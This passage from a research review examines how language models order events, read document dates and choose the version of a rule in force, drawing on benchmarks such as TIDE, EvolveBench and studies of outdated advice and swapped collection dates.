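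Four models beat the always-before program on macro-F1, but none matched its accuracy, mainly because so many of their cells counted as unanswered. If a row had the wrong number of symbols, the scoring program could not match its symbols to events, so it discarded the whole row. DeepSeek lost 18% of its rows this way, most of them off by exactly one symbol. The problem was worst in long grids. DeepSeek answered nearly every cell for passages with up to 15 events but only a third of the cells for passages with more than 40, where its output also often reached the length limit.

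The researchers then wrote a second scoring program that recovers part of a row with an extra or missing symbol. It reads the row once counting from the left and once counting from the right. The program accepts a cell's symbol if both readings agree, because the location of the error doesn't affect that cell. It fills some of the remaining gaps from the other half of the grid.

With this program, DeepSeek's share of answered pairs rose from 60% to 84%, and its accuracy rose from 15.5 points below the always-before program to about level with it. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy rose from 0.350 to 0.580. Malformed output thus accounts for most of the two models' shortfall in accuracy, but for much less of the low macro-F1, which rose only from 0.270 to 0.301 for DeepSeek. The rest of the low macro-F1 comes from the rarer relations, and no model scored above 0.07 on either of the two in which events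 partly overlap.

### A timeline can be consistent and wrong

A grid can contain contradictions. The crack may be listed before the failure in one half and after it in the other, or three events may form a loop, with A before B, B before C, and C before A. These contradictions are easy to find without knowing the right answers, so looking for them might seem a good way to check a model's work.

DeepSeek contradicted itself in 0.3% of the pairs that it answered in both directions, and Qwen in 37.6%. DeepSeek was still wrong on about a quarter of the pairs it answered. Sakhawat and colleagues used a program to turn each grid into the nearest one without contradictions. This raised accuracy over all pairs by 6 to 14 points, but almost all of the gain came from filling empty cells. Filling those cells with "before" worked better, giving DeepSeek an accuracy of 0.702 instead of 0.591.

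A check for contradictions among a model's answers will not detect that the model has mistaken the order of mention for the order of events. If a model places every event in the order the text mentions it, its answers will not conflict, because they all follow a single sequence, but every flashback will be in the wrong place.

The errors also seem to come from misreading the text rather than from failing to combine facts. When DeepSeek gave the wrong relation between two events at least two sentences apart, its other answers included two correct ones that together implied the right relation only 4.4% of the time. When it gave the right relation, they did so 78% of the time. DeepSeek's errors about two events were usually accompanied by errors about how those events related to the ones around them.

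### When the list and the story both run backwards

Each model in this study saw the events in two orders, the narration order of the passage and the presentation order of the event list. The two agree for 93% of pairs, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is following. Sakhawat and colleagues separated them by sorting the before-and-after pairs that each model had answered into four groups. With the crack and the failure, the groups would be:

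- The text mentions the crack first, and so does the list.
- The text mentions the failure first, but the list has the crack first.
- The text mentions the crack first, but the list has the failure first.
- Both have the failure first.

DeepSeek was right on 0.909 of pairs in the first group, where both orders are correct. It did just as well in the two groups with one misleading order, at 0.916 and 0.923. Its accuracy fell only when both orders were misleading, to 0.739. Its error rate in that group was about three times as high as in the others, though it still got most pairs right despite both cues. GPT-6-Luna followed the same pattern and fell to 0.711 when both orders were misleading.

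Gemini, by contrast, seems to have relied on position in the list. Its accuracy was 0.375 and 0.232 in the two groups where the list had the later event first, whatever the order in the text. The order in which a user lists events may therefore influence how such a model sorts them.

The study's first statistical test nevertheless found no significant effect of reversed narration for any model. The test was a regression, which estimates how one factor changes the odds of a correct answer while other factors stay fixed. One of these fixed factors was whether the correct answer was "before" or "after".

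A scored pair always runs from the event higher on the list to the event lower on it. If the right answer is "after", the higher event happened later, so the list is backwards. If it is "before", the list is in the correct order. The right answer and the order of the list are the same variable. As Sakhawat and colleagues explain, the test therefore could not detect a drop that depends on the list and the text being backwards together.

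They ran a second regression that left out the right answer and included a term for the combination. This time the effect was significant for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but not for GPT-6-Luna. The size of DeepSeek's effect can be checked roughly by hand. Its odds of being right were about 10 to 1 with both orders correct, and 11 to 1 and 12 to 1 with only one or the other misleading. If the two cues acted independently, the odds with both misleading would be about 11 × 12 / 10, or 13 to 1. The actual odds were 2.8 to 1, which is 0.22 times as high and agrees with the regression's estimate of 0.222.

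Flashbacks therefore seem to be a real weakness, but its size is uncertain. The models are mostly small, cheap versions, and the experiment cost less than nine dollars. Each model answered each passage once, from one prompt and in one output format, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary on a second run. The comparison of the four groups covers only pairs that a model answered, and these come disproportionately from short passages. DeepSeek's figure of 0.739 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.640 to 0.833.

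The researchers did not measure how far two annotators would agree on the full collection, so there is no human score to compare with. The answer key also contradicts itself in 32 passages, where event A ends exactly when B begins, B ends exactly when C begins, and A also ends exactly when C begins, which leaves no time for B. Each passage is a single invented story, so the study does not show whether a model would use the dates at the top of a set of documents, which are better evidence than narration order.

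### Pictures and lists of facts

A related effect appears when models compare sentences with pictures. In *Burn After Reading*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of pictures in the right order and asked whether a statement about two of the events was true. "A before B" mentions the events in the order they supposedly happened, and "B after A" mentions them in reverse. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best models, in percent. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 82% on statements of this type.

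| Wording | True statements | False statements | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | 67.8 | 59.7 | 63.8 |
| B after A | 67.2 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| A. Then, B | 71.5 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
| B. Earlier, A | 74.8 | 38.5 | 56.7 |

The models did better with "before" than with "after", and better with "then" than with "earlier". Song and colleagues see this as evidence that time relations are easier when the order of the words mirrors the order of events. But the advantage comes almost entirely from the false statements. A false statement with "after" or "earlier" mentions the two events in the same order as the pictures, and the models often accepted it as true. Matching the two orders is probably only part of the explanation, because it should also have led the models to reject many true statements with "earlier", and they did slightly better on those than on true statements with "then". The models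 also generally tended to answer "true".

Position still affected performance in *Order Matters* (2026), a newer picture test. Models spotted more easily that two adjacent pictures had been swapped when the swap was near the end of a sequence than when it was earlier. In one example, the model LLaVA-Critic received four shuffled, undated historical pictures and simply returned their labels in reverse, from D to A.

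Fatemi and colleagues directly tested whether the order of written facts affects models' answers. They invented facts about coded entities, gave each fact a start and an end year, and asked questions such as who held a position in 1932. Because every fact included its dates, the order of the list should not have affected the answers. They tried five orders, with 560 questions for each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

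| Order of the facts | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 45.7 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| By start year, then relation | 47.7 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| By start year, then entity | 49.1 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| By relation, then start year | 54.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| By entity, then start year | 73.6 | 62.6 | 75.0 |

Sorting the facts by date changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.4 points compared with shuffling them. Grouping the facts by entity and then sorting each group by date raised Claude's accuracy by 28 points and Gemini's by 12. This is like listing all the coaches of one club together, so that the model doesn't have to search the whole list for them. Fatemi and colleagues write that shuffling always gave the worst results and grouping by entity the best, but GPT-4 did best with facts grouped by relation, and did marginally worse with one of the date orders than with shuffled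 facts. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order, but the results suggest that sorting documents by date alone could help less than expected.

### Whole documents with their dates

The most direct test of this error would be to give a model the four crane documents in full, with their dates visible, in each of the 24 possible orders and ask the same questions every time. If the answers changed, the order must have influenced them, and a researcher could then check whether the wrong timelines matched the order in which the documents were presented.

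Very few experiments vary the order of dated documents. Debeljak, Mladenić and Kenda shuffled whole news articles but removed the dates at the top. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026) is about the order of sentences within documents. Oh and colleagues come closest, with two dated versions of the same Wikipedia page. They showed the older version first in half of the trials and the newer one first in the other half. However, they were studying the collection date, so they averaged the two halves to cancel out any effect of order, and the size of that effect cannot be recovered from the averages.

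Studies of undated material show that position can matter, but they disagree on which position models favour. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) measures how much each piece of conflicting evidence contributes to an answer. The first piece had the most influence, even after random shuffling. In Llama 3.1 8B, it accounted for 59% of the total when the conflict came from an ambiguous question, compared with 29% for the second piece. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025), which covers questions that need facts from several documents, reports that models usually paid most attention to the last document. Changing the order of the relevant documents made little difference to models without extra training, although they did better when those documents were close together.

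With the crane documents, a model that favours the first position would favour the accident report, and one that favours the last would favour the manual. In a pile sorted from oldest to newest, the last document is also the newest, so a test that used only that order could not show whether a model chose the document for its date or its position.

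## Finding the version in force on a given date

A model that reads every date correctly still has to choose between the documents. "Prefer the newest" is too simple a rule, as the crane order showed, and it also fails for withdrawn texts.

### A rule for choosing the version

Suppose that a rule has had n versions, which took effect on the dates d₁ < d₂ < … < dₙ. For a question date t, the version in force is the one with the latest effective date that is not after t, leaving out any version that somebody had revoked by then:

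version in force at t = the version k with the largest dₖ, such that dₖ ≤ t and k is unrevoked at t.

For the crane's weight limit, d₁ is 2 January (40 tonnes) and d₂ is 1 July (30 tonnes), so the formula gives 40 tonnes for 3 June. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones that use only the document dates of the manual and the order.

| Question date | Version in force | Newest document | Newest document issued by the question date |
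|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 40 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| 3 June | 40 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| 1 July | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes |

Ignoring documents from after the question date still gives the wrong limit for the 57 days from 5 May to 30 June. The date to compare with t is the effective date, not the document date or the date a copy was collected.

If t is earlier than d₁, the formula returns nothing. A model asked about the limit in December 2024 should therefore answer that these documents do not contain it.

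Revocation needs more care. If the managers had withdrawn the order on 25 June, before it took effect, the formula would skip it and correctly return 40 tonnes for August. If they had withdrawn it in September, the formula would again fall back on the manual. But a withdrawal can also leave no limit at all, and then the manual's limit must count as revoked too. Only the text of the withdrawal, or a general rule about such cases, can settle whether the manual's limit applies again.

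### A newer text and a question about the past

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when given a text from later than the date in the question. It used facts that change over time, such as who leads a country or which club an athlete plays for. One example asks who was president of the United States on 11 July 2007 and supplies a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. A model that relies on the newest text will answer Trump instead of George W. Bush. A second test asked about the end of 2024 and supplied a paragraph about an earlier state of affairs.

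Across the five models compared in detail, the later text reduced the share of right answers by a relative 48% on average (about 25 percentage points), and the earlier text reduced it by 18% (about 10 points). The effect varied greatly between models. The later text lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score only from 67 to 61, but lowered that of Qwen2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, from 55 to 27. When the researchers removed the dates from the later text, GPT-4o gave that text's answer 40% of the time, up from 15%. The dates had therefore made GPT-4o less likely to be misled, but had not prevented the error entirely.

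Other questions were about dates for which no answer exists, such as a day in 2050. GPT-4o correctly replied "Unknown" to 99% of the questions about the future, while Llama 3 8B did so for 2%.

Models that answer from memory often make the opposite mistake, giving an old answer to a question about the present. In *When Facts Change* (2025), Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues asked 12 models about cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft and about disease outbreaks, without supplying any documents. The correct answer in their test, evolveQA, is the latest one before each model's training cut-off. In free-form answers, most models scored markedly lower on facts that had changed than on stable facts from the same sources, by up to 31 points.

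Many of these models had probably seen the newer fact in training. On questions where their free-form answer was outdated, they picked the current answer from a list of options 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the source, though some of those choices will have been lucky guesses. Adding the current date to the prompt generally did not help.

### 3,050 questions about customs rules

Unlike these two tests, the TIDE benchmark from *Time Present and Time Past* (August 2026) uses texts that amend one another. The researchers collected 644 official customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Most are short orders that change a rate, a code or a condition starting on a specified day. The documents mix Bangla with English, and 97% give dates in both the Bangla and Gregorian calendars.

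A model grouped the provisions on each subject into a dated history and wrote questions from it. Two customs experts judged about 95% of the resulting answers fully correct, then repaired or replaced the rest.

The duty-free allowance for airline crew shows why the latest or highest value is a poor guess for the version in force on a given date. The allowance was 100 dollars in 2012, 300 dollars from 2016 and 150 dollars from June 2025. For a flight in 2020, the 2016 version was in force. When the researchers asked what had happened nine years after the 2016 rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an increase to 400 dollars in 2024, and Qwen3.6 gave an increase to 500 dollars in 2023. Both answers seem to rest on the assumption that allowances only go up.

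A repeal can also leave a rule unchanged. A 2010 order set a 1% threshold for a duty concession on industrial machinery. A 2016 order repealed the earlier order and set the same threshold again. A reader who noticed only the repeal would conclude that the concession had ended.

The researchers tested nine models released between August 2025 and May 2026, with reasoning switched on. Each model answered in three conditions: from memory, with up to ten clauses found by a search program, and with the full documents behind the reference answer. For most free-text questions, a panel of three models voted on whether an answer matched the reference in content and date. One of the three, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was also among the nine tested. If the reference contained one date and the model got it wrong, the answer scored zero. The table gives the best score any model reached on each task, in percent,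 so different cells can belong to different models.

| Task | Questions | From memory | With search | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a document, code or date from four options | 354 | 70.2 | 85.0 | 91.9 |
| Find a value set by one document | 562 | 41.8 | 94.1 | 88.0 |
| Judge whether a statement is accurate | 498 | 61.9 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| Find the rule in force, using several documents | 363 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
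| Find what changed at a date such as "six years later" | 463 | 12.4 | 48.0 | 68.0 |
| Sort events with their dates removed | 207 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 66.7 |
| Explain how or why a rule changed | 487 | 28.0 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
| Answer correctly despite a wrong version in the prompt | 116 | 7.9 | 25.1 | 27.6 |
| Average of the eight tasks | 3,050 | 35.4 | 58.1 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest average score, 68.5. The average weights all eight tasks equally, so the 116 questions with a wrong version in the prompt count as much in total as the 562 about a single document. If every question counted equally, GPT-5.2 would score about 73.

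Choosing between versions made the task harder. With the right documents supplied, GPT-5.2 scored 87 when it needed a value from one document and 75 when it had to compare several. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell further, from 88 to 64. The two tasks use different questions, so these gaps only roughly measure how much difficulty choosing adds.

Search did slightly better than giving the model the full documents when one clause was enough to answer the question, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to read. It did worse when the answer depended on several versions. The search program compared meanings and ignored dates, so it could return an old clause without its replacement. In one case it returned neighbouring orders instead of the order that replaced a tariff code, and Kimi K2.5 replied that it could find no information about the change.

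The sorting result is less certain than the others. In the main results, which use exact-match scores, the nine models averaged 35 points higher with the full documents than from memory. According to an appendix, the score with full documents gives partial credit, and the gain is only 17 points.

Across all nine models, 29% of answers stayed wrong even with the right documents in the prompt. Asked for the legal basis of customs rules on 29 May 2024, DeepSeek V4 Flash named the Customs Act of 1969 instead of the Act of 2023. In another 5.5% of cases, a model answered correctly from memory but gave a wrong answer when it had the documents. Gemini correctly answered from memory that a set of rules came into force on 5 June 2016, but changed its answer to 2 June when given the document, which has the date in Bangla.

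These results come from one country's customs law, and the documents seem especially hard. Models may do better on regulations that use a single language and calendar. The search program was also basic, so one that takes dates into account might close some of the gap between using search and using the full documents.

### A wrong version in the prompt

The lowest scores in TIDE come from prompts that begin with a false claim about the rules. One example is a question about whether a 2017 notification set up duty concessions for makers of LED lamps, preceded by the false claim that it did. The reference answer is no, because that notification concerned only mobile phones. The answer also includes the later history, in which the concessions for lamps came in 2022 and moved to a new legal basis in 2024. Even with the right documents, the best model, Kimi K2.5, fully answered only 27.6% of such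 questions. GPT-5.2 fully answered about one fewer.

*Time Present and Time Past* concludes that models trust a confident false claim over an official text, but its more detailed figures support a milder reading. When given the right documents, the models adopted the false claim 16% of the time and gave the official value 66% of the time, although on average they fully answered only 21% of the questions. The scoring probably explains much of that difference. A model that replied "No, that notification was about mobile phones" would have rejected the false claim, but would not have earned full marks unless it also gave the later dates.

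Without documents, the models had only their memory to check the false claim against, and they adopted it 65% of the time. Even with the documents, they pointed out the conflict in only about a quarter of their answers. This is more worrying for everyday use, because somebody who had pasted in the wrong version by mistake would often not find out.

### Outdated advice and correct answers

An outdated text may be harder to dismiss than a false claim, because it was once correct. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One medical case concerns beta-blockers, which doctors once routinely recommended after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Later guidance withdrew or narrowed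 that recommendation.

Each case has a question, a current answer and an old answer. The researchers first asked the question alone, then asked it again with a dated line of text recommending the old approach. They used two measures. The first, which they call poisoning, is how often the outdated text overturns a correct answer:

P = (questions right without the text but wrong with it) / (questions right without the text).

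Questions that the model gets wrong from the start don't count, so P measures only the harm that the text does. The other measure, G, concerns a text that was valid on one question date and had expired by a later one:

G = (share of old answers while the text is valid) − (share of old answers after it has expired).

G is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for a model that ignores the question date, whichever answer it tends to give.

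The table gives P as a percentage for prompts that included an instruction to follow the dated text if it conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |

The larger models were not consistently more accurate when given the outdated text, and in medicine they did worse. When the researchers supplied the current recommendation instead, these four models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. They seem to have followed whichever text they received.

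The instruction accounts for a large part of these rates. On the medical questions, with a neutral heading and no instruction, the outdated text overturned 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 75% and 66%. In the other three fields, the two models' rates ranged from 15% to 44% without the instruction and from 20% to 62% with it.

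The table's prompts also labelled the old text "most current". This label alone raised Qwen's rate on the medical questions from 37% to 61%, but had little effect on Llama. When the prompt also included the instruction, the label made no detectable difference to either model.

GPT-5.5, a much newer model, answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without a text. An outdated text still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, or 89%. It overturned 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, or 20% across the three. Those samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The study does not establish why medicine was so much worse.

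Models apparently still use a text after noticing that it may be out of date. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical texts "superseded". It could correctly answer 53 of the questions about these texts unaided, but got 35 of those wrong when told to follow the text. However, it also labelled 39 of the 87 current texts "superseded", so the label is weak evidence that it recognised the change.

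### Stating when a text ceased to apply

Current and outdated texts recommend different things, so a model might follow one more readily because of its content. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. They kept the old text, the question and the two possible answers the same, and changed only the question date, using one date when the old text was still valid and one after it had expired.

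Each case appeared in three versions. One gave only the dates, and the other two added the day the text ceased to apply, one in a sentence and the other in a small table. The results below are values of G.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
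| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When an end date was stated, they switched in 47 to 50. The small models improved much less.

The two conditions do not contain the same information. The dates-only condition gives a document date and a later question date, which do not show that anything changed in between. Someone with only the crane manual would reasonably assume that its limit still held in August. A model could switch correctly in the dates-only condition only if it remembered the reversal from its training.

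Lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain this, though. Llama 3.1 70B answered 232 of the 317 questions (73%) correctly without any text. If the same rate held for these 50 cases, it could give the current answer without any text in about 36 of them, but it switched in 7. It may have learned the new advice without learning when that advice replaced the old.

The result suggests that putting the end date next to the text would help, but someone has to find that date first. The manual doesn't give an end date for its limit, so a reader can work it out only from the order. TIDE's questions about several documents require this kind of work, and the best model got 75% of them right.

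### Swapping a model's internal states

Ahmed and colleagues also studied how the question date affects the answer inside the two large models. As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each piece of the text and updates them layer by layer. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the question date, copied the numbers at the question date from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

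Copying from the prompt in which the text was still valid moved the model's preference towards the old answer by as much as changing the date itself did. Copying in the other direction moved it towards the new answer. Copying the numbers at the text's own date instead, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

They made this swap at the start of processing, where it does little more than rewrite the date in the prompt, so a full effect is not surprising. A more informative result is the layer by which the date's influence reaches the point where the model forms its answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, 75% of the effect had reached that point by layer 39, about halfway through the model. It arrived later in Qwen2.5 72B, with 80% there by layer 63.

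Some of the attention heads involved also helped the models decide which of two ordinary dates was later and whether a number was above a threshold. The models therefore seem to handle a stated end date by plain comparison, without a special mechanism for judging whether a text still applies. This fits their good results when the prompt supplied both dates. The researchers used 20 cases per model, all ones in which the model already switched correctly, so the experiment explains successes better than failures.

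### Ranking newer documents higher

Another way to reduce these errors is to keep outdated texts from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. For every question, the collection held one current text and two outdated ones. The re-ranker gave each text the score

s = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing an earlier one.

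Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The table gives the poisoning rates, in percent, when the dates were correct.

| Field | Model | Ordinary search | With the re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 54.0 |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9 | 56.3 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62.1 | 52.9 |

The rates fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points but stayed above 50% in every row. Three of the four falls were statistically significant. Without dates, the changes ranged from an improvement of 4.0 points to a loss of 1.1, and none was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current text, which made it worse than ordinary search.

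This method is a softer form of "prefer the newest". It suits the study's questions, which all concern the present, but the formula does not include the question date. If the formula compared the crane's manual and order by full date, the manual would get 0 for recency and the order 1. The order would also get the extra 0.1 if it mentioned the limit it replaced. The manual could then score at most 0.5 and the order would score at least 0.6, whatever the question date. Because the formula uses only years and both documents are from 2025, it would actually give them the same recency score.

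### Old models and instructions to trust the text

Much of this evidence comes from old models. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, all from 2024, supply most of the results on outdated texts and all of the results on stated end dates. None of the four studies includes GPT-6 or any Claude Fable model. Results for the newer models they do include are mixed. GPT-5.5 kept about 80% of its correct answers outside medicine, but in medicine it did about as badly as Llama 3.1 70B. The models in TIDE are at most a year and a half old, and none came close to a perfect score on questions about several versions.

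The objection about instructions is stronger. A user who tells a model to follow a text over its own knowledge may have a good reason, such as wanting to learn what a company's old handbook required. A model that follows the instruction has not necessarily misunderstood the dates. The rates with the instruction, up to 91%, therefore measure obedience as well as poor judgement. GPT-5.5's result probably has the same weakness, since the study's standard prompt included the instruction.

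The rates without the instruction are a better guide to whether a model can tell that a text has expired. They are lower, but an outdated line still overturned about a third of the two small models' correct medical answers. That line contained only a year and a recommendation. Real amendments usually contain more clues, such as an effective date or the name of the text they replace, and a current model that can reason before answering may use them better.

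## Documents with several dates, or none

A model needs the correct date of each document to choose the version in force. Some documents have a misleading date. Others have none, so the model has to infer one from the contents.

### What each kind of date can show

Project Gutenberg, a free online library, offers *The Crossing*, a 1904 novel by the American writer Winston Churchill. The library's record gives only 2004, the year it released its copy. Momen, Schaaf and Mehler explain in *Filling the Temporal Void* (2025) that web crawlers and other library sites often record these release dates as publication dates. A model that relied on such a site would date the novel a century too late.

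| Date | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | What the writer could have known | When anyone else could read the text |
| Revision | When somebody saved a change to the text | When the facts changed, since the edit may correct an old mistake |
| Publication | When readers could get this edition | When the author wrote the text |
| Collection | That the text existed by that day | How old the text already was |

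A text can be published centuries after it was written. *SiDiaC-v.2.0* (2026), a collection of historical texts in Sinhala, therefore dates texts by when they were written, or sometimes by the author's lifespan, rather than relying on the issue dates in the library's catalogue. A handwritten copy can also be much later than the text it reproduces. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) points out that a program that sees only the words of a first-century copy of Homer would date Homer's language, not the copy.

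Version numbers can also give the wrong order. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026) covers the archive of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of rocket theory. One of his works survives in two variants. Variant 1 dates from 19 October 1920 and variant 2 from 1 September. Archivists numbered the papers in the order they arranged them.

### Swapping two collection dates

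Oh and colleagues tested whether a collection date can change a model's answer when the texts stay the same. They gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and a question whose answer had changed between them. Each version had a revision timestamp, which records when somebody saved it on Wikipedia, and a collection date. They then swapped the two collection dates and changed nothing else.

One question asks which team the ice-hockey player Jordan Harris plays for, with 16 July 2025 as the question date.

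| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision timestamp | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date before the swap | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date after the swap | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The answer is the Boston Bruins both times, because the newer version already existed on 16 July. That version lists Columbus among Harris's former teams. The prompt also explained what a collection date means. But after the swap, the older version's collection date matches the question date.

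On 595 pages, the swap lowered exact match by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models. Phi-4 fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. The share of answers matching the older version rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points, so the models were mostly switching to the outdated answer. The table gives the percentage-point fall in exact match for each model and test.

| Model | 595 pages | 128 other pages | Same 128 pages, with an instruction to ignore collection dates | 128 invented records |
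|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 95.7 |
| Phi-4 | 47.3 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 94.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 51.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 37.6 | 40.6 | 37.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48.8 | 53.1 | 50.8 | 92.2 |

Instructing the models to choose between versions using the text and the revision timestamp, rather than the collection date, made almost no difference.

The invented records described events such as a fictional company moving its headquarters to another city, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. With no collection dates, every model was right at least 96.9% of the time. After the swap, no model was right more than 7.4% of the time. Accuracy fell further than on Wikipedia partly because the models started close to 100%. The invented records also lack clues such as a list of former teams, but the researchers did not test whether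 that matters.

### Which dates caused the errors

After the swap, the older version has the collection date that matches the question date. That date is also the earlier of the two, so the models might have preferred the version with the earlier collection date. To test this, Oh and colleagues used the question date and the day before it as the collection dates, which made the matching date the later one. Exact match still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points on the 497 pages where this was possible.

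Scores still fell by 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question wrote the month in words and the collection dates stayed in figures, so the models were not just matching identical strings of characters. Telling the models that both texts were archived versions of one page did not help, and scores fell by 42.2 to 57.8 points.

The dates do not have to match exactly. In another test, one version had a collection date a day after the question date and the other a week after. Four of the five models lost 28 to 39 points when the older version had the nearer date, while Qwen2.5 7B was unaffected. But when both collection dates were months after the question date, swapping them changed scores by at most 6.2 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The risk is therefore greater for a system that fetches pages every day and answers questions about the present than for an archive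 downloaded long after the events.

A date that should not have mattered changed a large share of the answers here, whereas in Ahmed and colleagues' study of outdated advice, dates that should have changed the answers had little effect on their own. Models seem to respond to dates without reliably working out what each one refers to. Their answers also changed when the prompt described the dates as administrative and unrelated to how current the text was.

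The simplest remedy is to leave collection dates out unless a question needs them. Oh and colleagues fetched all their pages on a single day in October 2026. Showing that date for both versions lowered exact-match scores by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with omitting it, and the loss was clear in three of the five models. A program can also pick the latest version saved on or before the question date and give the model only that one. For questions about the earlier of two dates, this raised scores by 15.0 to 30.9 points over supplying both versions without collection dates. The method needs a reliable version history, and it can discard a later correction of an old mistake.

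### GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the effect of reasoning

Reasoning made Qwen3.5 35B much less sensitive to the swap. Its exact match score fell by 30.1 points without reasoning and by 11.1 points with it, under otherwise identical settings. But results varied widely between two other models that also reasoned before answering, with Ministral 3 14B losing 13.1 points and Nemotron 3 Nano losing 51.8.

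The swap barely affected two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on Wikipedia pages. The table gives exact match in percent before and after the swap.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after | Invented, before | Invented, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 67.6 | 66.4 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 66.4 | 65.6 | 100 | 99.6 |
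| Claude Fable 5.1 | High | 74.6 | 74.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Low | 71.5 | 69.1 | 100 | 85.9 |

None of the changes on Wikipedia pages is distinguishable from zero. Memory is unlikely to explain this stability. Without the pages, GPT-6 Astra matched the right answer 21.9% of the time at high effort, and Claude did so 7.8% of the time. The swap also had little effect on the questions they missed without the pages.

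The one large fall was for Claude at low effort, and it comes mostly from the form of the answers. Of 256 answers after the swap, 220 matched exactly, 14 gave the right answer with extra words, 21 mentioned both the old and the new answer, and one gave the old answer alone. Mentioning both may still confuse a reader, but Claude, unlike the smaller models, was not replacing the new fact with the old one.

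A misleading collection date therefore seems to be a minor risk for the strongest current models, at least with two short versions of one page. It remains a serious risk for smaller models, especially without reasoning. The experiment cannot show whether general ability or reasoning protected the two strong models, because reasoning cannot be switched off in either. Both models also answered only once per arrangement.

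### Working out a missing date

The events a document mentions can limit when it was written. A note that describes the crane's failure as a past event cannot be older than 3 June. Sometimes a reader has to combine clues. *Neural Graph Embedding Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of an undated text that mentions 1995 and then something that happened "four years after". The right date is 1999, but earlier programs favoured a year close to 1995. The latest date in a text is not always a safe guide either. The managers wrote their order about the crane on 5 May, but it mentions 1 July.

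A text must be at least as old as its oldest surviving copy, so copies can show the latest date it could have been written. Piryani and colleagues describe a method that uses archived snapshots to date separate parts of a web page. If a sentence is missing from a March snapshot but appears in an April one, somebody probably added it between the two.

Spelling, vocabulary and style give a rougher date. Raihan and Zampieri (2026), in *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, asked models to assign short passages to broad periods. The English texts, from 1710 to 1920, fell into three 70-year periods. The table gives macro-F1 for models that had seen five worked examples. The baseline is a conventional program that classifies texts by word frequency.

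| Length of passage | Baseline | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 50 tokens | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

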